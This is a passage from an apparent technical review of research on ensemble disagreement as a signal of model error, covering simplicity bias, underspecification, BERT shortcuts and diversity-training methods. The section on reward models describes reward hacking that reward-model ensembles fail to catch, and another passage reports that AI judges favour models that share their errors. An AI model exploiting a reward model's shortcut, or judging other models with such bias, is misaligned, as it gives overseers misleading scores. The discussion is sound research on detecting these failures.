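| Evidential regression (one network trained to output its own uncertainty) | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.269 |
| Bayesian network with a learned bell curve for each weight | 0.079 | 0.009 | 0.127 |
| Laplace approximation (a bell curve fitted around one trained network) | 4.211 | 0.487 | 0.133 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (slow but more faithful sampling of the posterior) | 2.131 | 0.378 | 0.179 |

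With 100 examples, five of the eight methods gave less than a quarter of the reference variance. Jiménez and colleagues write that the estimates fall systematically below the reference for all methods, but the averages in the last two rows are far above it. They attribute the high Bayesian estimates to a failure to learn the curve from so little data. The size of an estimate is also a poor guide to the size of the error. The Laplace approximation's variance was about 600 times the deep ensemble's, yet its average deviation from the true curve was slightly smaller.

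A single rapidly oscillating curve is a deliberately hard case, so they repeated the test on the durations of New York taxi trips. They had no formula for generating new data, so they divided 1.2 million training trips into 100 subsets and trained five networks on each. The variance of the predicted log duration averaged 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from the random seeds. A deep ensemble trained on 1% of the trips gave 0.0083, about two-thirds of the total, while Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave 0.1148, about nine times the total.

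On the taxi data, the deep ensemble's average noise estimate was 0.1222, almost the same as the reference value of 0.1218. But the reference value is itself an estimate from five networks trained on all the trips, so it would include any error those networks share.

### Agreement on a missed peak

*Decomposing and Assessing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Wind Power Forecasting* (Chen and Yu, 2026) uses the standard split of squared error into noise, variance and squared bias. Bias here is the gap between the truth and the average of the models that a method actually produced, so it includes any error that a different training set would have removed.

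One experiment compared three methods on five datasets generated around the curve x sin x, with noise that grows with x. These are the average results for 100 training examples, where the true noise variance is 3.09.

| Method | Estimated noise | Epistemic variance | Squared error of the average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network with learned bell curves | 11.10 | 0.44 | 8.88 |
| Random removal of connections (similar to dropout) | 3.50 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
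| Deep ensemble of five | 3.33 | 0.63 | 0.33 |

The Bayesian network had the lowest epistemic variance and by far the largest error, about 20 times that variance. It underestimated the height of the curve's last peak, and its sampled versions mostly made the same mistake. Much of the error appeared in its noise estimate instead of its epistemic variance. With 1,000 examples, the network recovered the peak and its noise estimate fell to 3.27. The other two methods had fitted the curve's approximate shape with 100 examples, and their epistemic variance was larger than their squared error. In this test, low disagreement was misleading only for the method that had fitted the curve badly.

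Chen and Yu then tested the methods on a known shift. The training inputs ran from 0 to 10, and the new inputs from 10 to 15. Just past 10 the true curve turns upwards, but the predictions of all three methods continued downwards. Their disagreement rose outside the training range, which would have given some warning, but it was still smaller than the squared error near the next peak. Intervals that should have contained 90% of the outcomes contained only 30–35%.

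Disagreement can also fall because training lasts longer. On records from a working wind turbine, Chen and Yu raised the limit on the Bayesian network's training from 800 to 3,200 passes through the data. Average disagreement fell by about 98%. The forecasts improved overall, but the share of outcomes inside the 90% intervals fell from 95.2% to 85.5%. A threshold for "low disagreement" chosen after the shorter training could not have been interpreted the same way after the longer training.

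### Networks that are too small

Most of the errors so far came from networks that could probably have represented the right curve. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (Bahl, Elmer and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that are too small for their task. Particle physicists use neural networks to replace slow calculations of squared amplitudes, which determine how likely a particular collision is. The calculated values contain essentially no noise, so nearly all the error comes from the network.

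Ensembles of networks with a single layer of 32 units overestimated 55.5% of the test amplitudes. A single network overestimated the same share as the average of all of them, and training ten times longer only lowered it to 54.6%. Networks with three layers of 128 units overestimated 50.2%, close to the 50% expected without a bias. The small networks' errors were worst for the largest amplitudes, where the bigger networks reduced the bias by up to a factor of a hundred.

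The ensembles were "repulsive", meaning that their training includes a term that pushes the members' predictions apart. The strength of the repulsion had little effect on the bias. With up to 128 members, the average relative error was roughly a constant plus a term proportional to 1/√(number of members). The second term is what averaging independent random errors would produce. The constant, about 0.00005, is the error the members share, which adding members doesn't reduce.

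An error this small may not matter in practice, but the same pattern would hold for a large one. Bahl and colleagues get better-calibrated uncertainties by training another network on the errors of the ensemble's average. Like the error predictor of Lahlou and colleagues, this network can learn only from errors on labelled examples. The ensembles did better when Bahl and colleagues left a gap in the training data or added noise to one region, because the learned uncertainties identified both problems.

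### Photographs with known distortions

Image benchmarks test larger networks and a wider range of shifts. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) published *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, which they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods under shift. They distorted photographs from two standard datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity.

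They measured calibration, which is how closely a network's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated network gives 80% confidence to each of a hundred answers, about 80 of them should be right. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For every method, accuracy and calibration got worse as the shift grew. Temperature scaling, a common remedy, adjusts a network's confidence using held-out familiar images. It worked well on familiar images, but much less well on strongly distorted ones.

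Ensembles of ten networks were usually best. On the worst quarter of the distorted CIFAR-10 sets, the calibration error was at least 0.288 for a single network, 0.180 after temperature scaling and 0.110 for an ensemble. Five networks were enough for most of the benefit. But even the ensembles could be badly overconfident. In a test with DNA sequences, some from kinds of bacteria absent from the training data, the best method was right on fewer than 65% of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence.

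These results show that averaging several networks helps, but not that disagreement between the networks detects the shift. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) separates the two by splitting an ensemble's total uncertainty into the variance between members and the members' average individual uncertainty. If disagreement gives an additional warning of unfamiliar inputs, this variance should be higher on shifted images than on unshifted images with the same average individual uncertainty.

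Abe and colleagues tested ten ensembles of five networks on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. The shifted images included new photographs collected in the same way as the originals, photographs from another source and artificially distorted ones. The variance among the members' predictions was higher on the shifted images overall, but it was nearly identical on familiar and shifted images with the same average member uncertainty. The remaining differences were a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant.

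So disagreement rose on shifted images because the individual networks were less certain there. Among images on which the networks were confident, splits like the one between "wall" and "coin" in the earlier CoinRun example were apparently no more common after the shift. When each network is confident about a shifted image, the networks will therefore usually agree, whether their answer is right or wrong. Abe and colleagues also found that a single larger network could match the ensemble's accuracy and uncertainty estimates.

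### Two estimates that measure nearly the same thing

The split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is useful only if the two parts can vary independently. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested this with 19 uncertainty methods. Twelve of these produce a range of predictions, so the entropy formula can split their uncertainty into the two parts. For each of the 12, they ranked the ImageNet test images by each part. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means no relation, was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all 12 methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for 11 of them.

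Some correlation between the two kinds of uncertainty is legitimate. Ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones, so networks have had less practice with them. Both kinds of uncertainty really are higher for these images. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated the true noise from how much human labellers disagreed. Using this and a related way of splitting uncertainty, they found that the unavoidable correlation was at most 0.45.

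Arithmetic may explain part of the rest. The two uncertainty estimates can't be negative and add up to the total uncertainty, so both must be small when the average prediction is confident. A confident wrong rule therefore produces low values of both, and comparing them adds little information.

Mucsányi and colleagues also tested which scores detect mildly distorted images. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a random distorted image scores higher than a random undistorted one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. Other scores often did better than the disagreement term. For one kind of ensemble, whose members share most of their layers, the standard formulas did no better than the uncertainty of an ordinary single network.

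The Mahalanobis method did best in the detection test. It measures how far the network's internal features for an image lie from those for the training images, and doesn't use disagreement. Its scores were nearly unrelated to disagreement among human labellers, and their correlation with an ordinary network's uncertainty was only 0.15. Combining the method with that uncertainty could therefore separate noise from shift more cleanly than the formulas do. But its lead depended on training with the same distortions used in the test, and disappeared when the distortions were made one level stronger. A distance measure might also miss a CoinRun level with a moved coin if the network's features contain little information about the coin's position.

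### When a better posterior does worse

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) showed that approximating the Bayesian posterior more accurately, an obvious response to poor uncertainty estimates, can make predictions worse. Covariate shift means that the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, averaging over a carefully sampled posterior beat a single conventionally trained network by over 5 percentage points in accuracy. On heavily pixelated images, averaging got 44% right and the single network got 69%.

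They explain the reversal with handwritten digits. In the standard MNIST dataset, some pixels near the edge are black, with a value of zero, in every training image. A weight that multiplies such a pixel has no effect on predictions for the training images, so the data provide no information about it. The posterior for that weight is the same as the prior, and each posterior draw gives it a random value. If noise makes those pixels nonzero in a test image, the random weights disturb the prediction. Conventional training with regularization pushes the unused weights towards zero, so the network ignores those pixels.

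The same problem arises whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant throughout the training data. Deep ensembles mostly avoid it because each member is a conventionally trained network. With one type of network, a Bayesian average did no better than guessing on digits altered by fog and brightness changes, while a deep ensemble still got over 90% right. Izmailov and colleagues improved the Bayesian results with a prior that keeps weights small in directions where the training data don't vary.

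This failure lowers accuracy, but the uncertainty estimate may still work, since networks with different random weights may well disagree on the corrupted images. Ignoring the edge pixels is right when they contain only noise. But the coin's place was also constant in the original CoinRun training set, and the agent needed to take it into account. Neither training set shows whether a constant feature will later be noise or be relevant to the task. Conventional training tends to make all the members of an ensemble ignore such a feature, which protects them from the noise but can also make them agree on the wrong rule.

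### Bias and variance that rise together

The strongest evidence for reading spread as a sign of error comes from *On Bias-Variance Alignment in Deep Models* (Chen, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024). Chen and colleagues compared bias and variance across individual inputs, whereas the textbook trade-off, in which larger models have less bias but more variance, compares them across model sizes. They trained 20 networks on ImageNet with different starting weights and different bootstrap samples of the data. For each test image, they calculated the variance of the predictions and the squared gap between the average prediction and the label.

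Among correctly classified images, an image's bias was approximately equal to its variance, so the two rose together. In four combinations of network and dataset, a straight line on a logarithmic scale accounted for at least 97.7% of the variation. The pattern also appeared in other network designs and in a language model that sorted questions by type. For such inputs, measuring the variance also gives a good estimate of the bias.

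For misclassified images, however, the squared bias is larger than the variance, sometimes by a lot. Across all images, the squared bias roughly limits the variance. High variance therefore implies high bias, but low variance implies low bias only if the image is correctly classified, and checking that requires the label. The earlier CoinRun ensembles that agreed on "coin" and on "wall" both fit this finding, although only the first was right.

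This limitation is often tolerable on familiar data, because a good classifier gets most images right, so low variance usually accompanies a correct answer. The alignment also depends on network size. It was strong in large networks that could fit their training data perfectly and absent in the smallest ones, which agrees with the shared errors that Bahl and colleagues found in small networks.

There are reasons to doubt that it would hold under a shift. One of Chen and colleagues' two theoretical explanations assumes that the networks are well calibrated, and Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration gets worse as shift grows. The main experiments also used standard test images, which resemble the training images. Suppose that all 20 networks have learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but not in general. On the standard test images the shortcut still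 works, so the networks are right and both bias and variance are low. On images where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, the networks could be just as confident and agree just as closely, while the bias is large. New starting weights and bootstrap samples may not break this agreement, just as resampling the CoinRun levels would not move the coin. Experiments that plant a shortcut in the data could test whether separately trained networks adopt the same one.

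## Training the model again: whether separate models share a wrong rule

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which they knew every feature that predicts the right answer. They could then check which features a network relied on, and whether a second network with different starting weights relied on the same ones.

In the main artificial datasets, each example is a list of 50 numbers with one of two labels. For a "linear" feature, one class has positive values and the other has negative values, so a single cut separates them. For a "slab" feature, the two classes alternate along the number line, so five slabs need four cuts and seven need six. A feature that needs fewer cuts counts as simpler.

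In one ensemble experiment, every feature was a five-slab feature and was enough on its own to predict the label. The training set was small, so each network reached only about 75% accuracy on new examples. Networks with different starting weights relied on different features, and combining the networks averaged out some of their errors. An ensemble of five improved accuracy by about 15%, and an ensemble of ten by about 20%.

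The other experiment combined seven-slab features with a single linear feature, which was uninformative in half of the examples. A rule based on the linear feature is right on the informative half and, by chance, on half of the rest, for an accuracy of 75%. Any of the seven-slab features would have allowed 100%. Yet every network relied on the linear feature alone, and all of them misclassified the same examples. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks stayed at 75%. Since there are only two labels, networks that misclassify the same example give the same wrong answer, so disagreement between them would not have revealed these errors.

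This preference for simple features is called simplicity bias, and it can be extreme. In a dataset with one linear feature and 249 slab features, shuffling the linear feature's values among the examples reduced a network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the others had no effect. The network did learn the slabs when the linear feature was absent. When each picture showed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck, image networks likewise used only the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

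A network with this bias can also be confident when the features it ignores all support the other answer. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues warn that methods for detecting distribution shift from a network's outputs may fail for this reason.

### One hundred versions of BERT

In real data it is less obvious which feature is simplest, and separately trained models can differ a lot. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence implies another. Fine-tuning means taking a model already trained on a large body of text (pretraining) and training it further on a particular task. The runs shared pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small added layer.

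On new examples like those in training, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, which includes sentence pairs on which common shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to answer "implied" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. The table shows the models' accuracy on four groups of pairs where a shortcut gives "implied" but the right answer is "not implied". Guessing would score 50%.

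| First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest accuracy | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. | The doctors resigned. | 0% | 0% | 3% |

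When the subject and object swapped places (first row), the worst model was always wrong and the best was right 66% of the time. These two models must therefore disagree on 66% of such pairs, which would be a clear warning in an ensemble containing both. On the passive sentences (third row), the average accuracy was 1%. Two randomly chosen models would each be wrong on about 99% of these pairs and could disagree on about 2% at most, so the same ensemble could detect the first wrong rule and miss this one.

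Word order might explain the difference. In the passive example, "senators", "helped" and "managers" appear in the same order in both sentences, so a model that had learned to compare word order would still give the wrong answer. In the first example, comparing the order would reveal the swap.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of the 100 models. Models that did relatively well on pairs with overlapping words lie in separate "basins" from models that failed. These basins are regions of low training error with higher error between them. A Bayesian approximation that covers only one basin could therefore miss a better rule that retraining would sometimes find.

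### Real differences and lucky scores

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a training procedure as underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models may behave very differently on data from other distributions.

In a simple epidemic model, the number of infections initially grows at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.4 with D = 5 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, but they lead to different epidemics later. D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model repeatedly from different starting values of D. The forecasts varied widely, and the range of starting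 values strongly affected their spread. The spread of an ensemble therefore depends both on what the data leave undetermined and on an arbitrary choice about where training starts.

They also trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet with different seeds. Accuracy on ordinary test images had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points across the copies. On heavily pixelated images, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary images did not predict which copies would do better on the pixelated ones.

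Different scores do not always mean that models have learned different rules. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports results from fine-tuning a smaller and a larger BERT model 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but an estimated 0.21 points would remain with unlimited test examples. Most of the variation came from which particular test examples each run happened to get right. For the larger model, an estimated 2.08 of the 2.24 points would remain, so its runs did differ in quality.

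D'Amour and colleagues checked for this by comparing the variation in accuracy between models with the variation expected if errors were randomly distributed among them. On ordinary ImageNet images, the variation was consistent with chance. On ObjectNet, whose photographs show familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, it was larger. Some models were therefore systematically better than others on the unusual photographs, a difference the ordinary test did not reveal.

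### Disagreement as an estimate of the error rate

If two models each make errors on a fraction ε of inputs, the rate at which they disagree can be anywhere from 0 to 2ε. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* that this rate was close to ε for several kinds of image networks. Someone could then estimate a network's error rate by training it a second time and counting disagreements on unlabelled images.

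They proved that the two rates are equal on average if the ensemble is calibrated in a suitable sense. Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B, and consider all inputs for which a fraction q of the trained networks answer A. Two randomly chosen networks disagree on such an input with probability

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

If the ensemble is calibrated, A is the right answer for a fraction q of these inputs. On those inputs, a randomly chosen network is wrong with probability 1 − q, and on the rest it is wrong with probability q. The error rate is therefore also 2q(1 − q). With q = 0.8, both rates are 32%.

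When every network answers A, their disagreement is zero, so the ensemble is calibrated only if A is always right. If every network has learned to run to the wall instead of to the coin, the ensemble fails this condition once the coin is no longer at the wall.

The table gives published figures for how far disagreement can fall below the error rate, even when the errors are less extreme. Error is the average for a single model, and disagreement is the average between two models.

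| Models | Test inputs | Error | Disagreement | Disagreement as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image networks with different starting weights (Jiang and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 33.7% | 30.7% | 0.91 |
| ResNet-50 with different seeds (D'Amour and colleagues) | ImageNet | 24.1% | 16.0% | 0.66 |
| The same ResNet-50 models | ObjectNet | 74.1% | 50.9% | 0.69 |
| BiT, a larger image network, fine-tuned from one pretrained model (D'Amour and colleagues) | ImageNet | 13.8% | 6.4% | 0.46 |
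| The same BiT models | ObjectNet | 48.0% | 25.3% | 0.53 |
| BERT, fine-tuned from one pretrained model (McCoy and colleagues) | Ordinary sentence pairs | about 16% | 6.9% | about 0.43 |

In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, networks trained on separate halves of the data with different starting weights had a disagreement rate of 34.8%, slightly above their error rate of 33.6%. In every other row, the models were trained on the same examples, and their disagreement rate is lower than their error rate.

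All 100 BERT models gave a wrong answer to the same 526 of 9,815 ordinary test examples, which explains some of the missing disagreement. These examples make up about a third of a typical model's errors. Some probably have wrong labels, but others require counting or knowledge of the world, and some contain the same kind of word overlap that misleads the models on HANS.

Models fine-tuned from a shared starting point have the lowest ratios in the table. Pretraining may give them common errors, but the tasks and model sizes also differ. Jiang and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their own tests under distribution shift. They trained networks on one of four styles of picture (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the others. Networks pretrained on ImageNet often satisfied the equality better than networks trained from scratch. The equality held approximately for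 all but three combinations of training and test styles. In two of the exceptions, networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches.

*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) argues that the guarantee is circular, because the ensemble must be calibrated on the new data and checking that requires the labels the method was meant to avoid. It also finds that calibration can get worse as the members disagree more, even on familiar data. The estimate can therefore be least reliable when disagreement is high, which is when people would most want to use it.

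### Correcting the estimate with many networks

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, developed an estimate that does not assume disagreement equals error. For many distribution shifts, a network's accuracy before the shift predicts its accuracy afterwards, according to a formula of the form

Φ⁻¹(accuracy after) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy before) + b.

Here Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Estimating a and b directly requires labels from the new data. Baek and colleagues found that the rate at which pairs of networks agree usually follows nearly the same line, and measuring agreement requires no labels.

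For CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, the agreement rates give a = 0.870 and b = −0.239. With these values, a network with 95% accuracy on clear images should have about 88.3% accuracy in fog. This estimate, made without labels, is close to the 87.4% given by the line fitted to the true accuracies.

On eight shifts for which the line held, the method's average error ranged from 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points, compared with 2.6 to 9.0 points when agreement was used directly as the estimate of accuracy. On two other datasets, containing images of cancer tissue and wildlife photographs, accuracy and agreement did not follow a clear line, and the error was about 5 points. Users can detect this problem beforehand by checking whether the agreement rates lie on a line, which doesn't require labels.

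That check would not detect a wrong rule that every network shares. Suppose many networks of varying skill have all learned to run to the wall, and their agreement stays the same when the coin moves. Their agreement rates would lie exactly on a line with a = 1 and b = 0, and the method would predict no loss of accuracy. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that no method can work for every shift without further assumptions. Their results show that networks' errors on common image benchmarks vary enough for agreement to be informative, but this may not hold for a new kind of shift.

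### Different pretraining and different developers

Changing the fine-tuning seed leaves most of a language model's training the same, so D'Amour and colleagues also pretrained the large version of BERT with five different seeds. They fine-tuned each resulting model 20 times for each of several tasks. Both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed affected the results on HANS.

The pretraining seed had an especially noticeable effect on how the models linked professions to gender. In one task, the models had to decide which person a pronoun referred to, and the sentence always contained enough information to tell. All the models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the ordinary test. But the correlation between a model's choices and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and models with the same pretraining seed tended to have similar values. An ensemble built from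 a single pretrained model would miss some of this variation.

The same question arises for reward models, which learn from human judgements to score a language model's answers. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. If the reward model has learned a shortcut, the language model may exploit it, which is known as reward hacking. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) compared ensembles of reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed with ensembles that also differed in their pretraining seed. Both did better than a single reward model, and different pretraining seeds helped more. But neither eliminated reward hacking, because all the members shared some errors. For example, language models trained for helpfulness increasingly wrote their answers as lists. If every reward model overrates lists, their scores will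 agree, and even a cautious rule such as using the lowest score will still reward lists.

Models from different developers vary in more ways, including their design and training data. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, two models choosing randomly among the wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Errors were more similar between models with the same developer or design, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed.

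Accurate models naturally agree often, because they are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure of the form

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. They would both be right on 81% of the questions and choose the same wrong answer on about 0.3%, so the expected agreement is 81.3%. If they agree on 90%, the measure is 0.46. The full version uses the probabilities the models give to each option, not only their top answers. By this measure too, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

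This trend is a problem for anyone who uses one language model to check another. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own. But some of the trend may come from faulty test questions. As models improve, questions with wrong answer keys make up a larger share of their apparent errors, and good models will agree on those questions because they all give the correct answer.

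### When to expect a shared wrong rule

Models will usually share a wrong rule if it improves their training scores. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and expect separately trained models to show the same defect. One of their examples is a network that diagnoses skin cancer from photographs. Doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious spots in some of the images, and the marks could reflect information not visible in the photograph. If they did, a network that ignored the ink would do worse on the training distribution, and there would be no reason to expect a different random seed to produce one.

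When two rules score equally well in training, as in CoinRun, networks tend to learn the easier one. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) proved this for a special case of very wide networks with one hidden layer. They assumed that the features are independent once the label is known, and that exactly one of them separates the classes with a single threshold. Under some further technical conditions, if training converges, the final network depends only on that feature, no matter how many others would also suffice. The final network is also the same whatever the random starting weights, so the members of an ensemble of such networks would not disagree. Practical networks are deeper and less uniform, but Morwani and colleagues found that networks trained on real photographs also used only a small part of the available information.

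When no rule is clearly simplest, a network's design can determine whether the random seed affects which rule it learns. McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which six types of language network were each trained 100 times on artificial data that fitted two grammatical rules equally well. Some types learned the same rule every time, while for others the rule varied between runs. Separately trained networks of the same type can therefore agree because of a bias in their design, even when the data favour neither rule.

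Networks with different designs can still share such a preference. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues trained three types of network on their artificial data. All three relied on the simplest feature, and nearly the same small change to the inputs misled each of them. Switching to other common activation functions, which determine how each unit responds to its input, made no difference either. Teney, Jiang and colleagues got different results in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) by learning new activation functions for particular tasks. Some of these led networks to use different image features in cases of shortcut learning. Simplicity bias therefore depends partly on the design, so models with less conventional designs could disagree where models that differ only in their seed do not.

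The starting weights can also matter if they already contain a different rule. When Shah, Tamuly and colleagues started training from networks that had learned the complex slab features, the networks still partly relied on those features after a linear feature became available. Random starting weights did not have this effect, even when the researchers made them ten times larger or smaller. This may be why a new pretraining seed changes a language model's behaviour more than a new fine-tuning seed does. If all the pretrained models favour the same shortcut, fine-tuning several of them will probably not make them disagree, and researchers may need to train them explicitly to differ.

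## Ensembles trained to disagree

Ordinary ensembles miss a shared shortcut because their training does not reward members for using different features. Several groups have therefore changed the training objective to search for rules that fit the training data equally well but make different predictions on other inputs, in the hope that one of them is the intended rule. If the search finds a second rule, its disagreement with the first reveals an ambiguity that retraining with new random seeds might never have shown.

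### Agreeing on old data and disagreeing on new data

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, introduced a method called D-BAT, short for "diversity-by-disagreement training". It uses labelled training examples and a second, unlabelled set from a different distribution. The first network learns in the usual way and, because of simplicity bias, tends to pick up the easiest feature. The second network then minimizes

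training loss + α × agreement with the first network on the unlabelled data,

where α sets how strongly the method pushes the networks apart. With two possible answers, 0 and 1, the agreement on an unlabelled example is

−log [p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' probabilities. The sum in brackets is the chance that the networks give different answers if each draws its answer independently. Suppose the first network gives 0.99 to "wall" on a CoinRun level with a moved coin. If the second network does the same, the penalty is 3.9. It falls to 0.69 if the second network is undecided, and to 0.02 if it gives 0.99 to "coin".

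Pagliardini and colleagues prove for a simple case that training a second network to disagree with the first leads it to use a different feature. Suppose each picture shows a digit and a vehicle. In training, 0 always appears with a car and 1 with a truck, and the first network looks only at the digit. In the unlabelled pictures, 0 appears with trucks and 1 with cars. The second network must use the vehicle to fit the training labels and disagree with the first on every unlabelled picture.

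The disagreement also gives an upper limit on the first network's error rate on the new data, provided that some rule is right on both the training data and the new data. That rule is one of the candidates that fit the training data, so the error rate can't exceed the first network's disagreement with the most different candidate. The wall-runner disagrees with "reach the coin" on every level with a moved coin, so its limit is 100%, and it is in fact always wrong on those levels. But an agent that had learned to reach the coin would get the same limit, because "go right" fits the training levels too. In practice the second network only approximates the most different candidate, so the measured disagreement may also be lower than the true limit.

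Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on pictures with a handwritten digit in one half and a harder image in the other. Both halves predicted the label in training, but only the harder half did in the test. They also used two more realistic datasets, one of tissue images from several hospitals and one of birds on land or water backgrounds that usually match the type of bird. The table shows test accuracy for the better of two networks.

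| Images | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled images like the test images | D-BAT, other unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and item of clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit and vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Tissue from different hospitals | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |
| Birds on land or water | 86.0% | 88.7% | not tested |

The last column of the digit-and-vehicle row shows results using unlabelled pictures that paired digits with animals and other objects but never with cars or trucks. Most of the gain disappeared with these pictures. The researchers also needed labels to choose the better of the two networks. For the digit pictures, they used validation images in which the digit was random.

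D-BAT also improved uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar images. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four networks on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, used the other five as the unlabelled set, and tested the ensembles on a separate dataset with different classes. Confidence was often above 90% for ordinary ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, but mostly below 70% for D-BAT. On familiar images, D-BAT's accuracy was 91.2%, compared with 92% for the ordinary ensemble.

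### Using different parts of the picture

*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier method that trains without shifted data. It uses input gradients, which measure how much a small change in each part of the input would alter a network's top score. For every training example and pair of networks, the method multiplies the two gradients number by number and adds up the products. The total is large when both networks respond to the same parts of the input in the same way. Training minimizes the networks' ordinary loss plus a multiple of these totals.

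The networks still have to agree on the training examples, but if their gradients differ, their predictions diverge as the input moves away from those examples.

The main experiment used collages of four small images: a handwritten digit, a photographed house number, an item of clothing and a CIFAR-10 photograph. In the training data, any one of the four images was enough to predict the label. In each test set, only one image still predicted the label, and the other three were random. The table gives the accuracy of the best network in each collection.

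| Networks | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ordinary networks with different seeds | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 8 diverse networks | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 96 diverse networks | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Network trained with only that image informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

All 32 ordinary networks used the digit and, without it, did no better than guessing, while the diverse collections included networks that used each of the four images.

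Teney and colleagues picked the best network for each test set by its score on that test set. They treat the result as what an ideal selection method could achieve, and stress that a real method needs information from outside the training data. The gains were also smaller on more natural images. On the benchmark of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, the best of 64 networks trained to disagree averaged 84.2%, compared with 82.9% for the best of 64 ordinary ones.

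### A few labels to choose between rules

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) leaves the choice of rule to a separate second stage. Its method, DivDis, first trains a single network with several "heads", which are output layers that share the rest of the network. All the heads learn the training labels. On unlabelled data from the new distribution, DivDis also minimizes the mutual information between the heads' answers, so that one head's answer helps as little as possible in predicting another's. An optional loss term keeps each head from giving the same answer to every input.

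The second stage finds the unlabelled examples on which the heads disagree most, asks a person to label a few of them, and keeps the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues give the example of a dataset where cows stand on grass and camels on sand. One head may learn to recognize the animal and another the background, and labelling a single image of a cow in the desert shows which head recognizes the animal.

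If one head had learned to reach the coin, a CoinRun level with a moved coin would rank near the top for labelling, whereas an ordinary ensemble whose members had all learned to run to the wall would rank it last.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of the bird pictures in which every water bird in training was on water and every land bird on land. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. An ordinary two-member ensemble scored 34.8%. Using labels to pick its better member raised this to 36.0%, while DivDis, which used 16 labels, reached 82.4%. The labels therefore helped little unless training had produced a good rule to pick. On the pictures of digits and vehicles, DivDis scored over 75%, and one label was enough to identify the better head.

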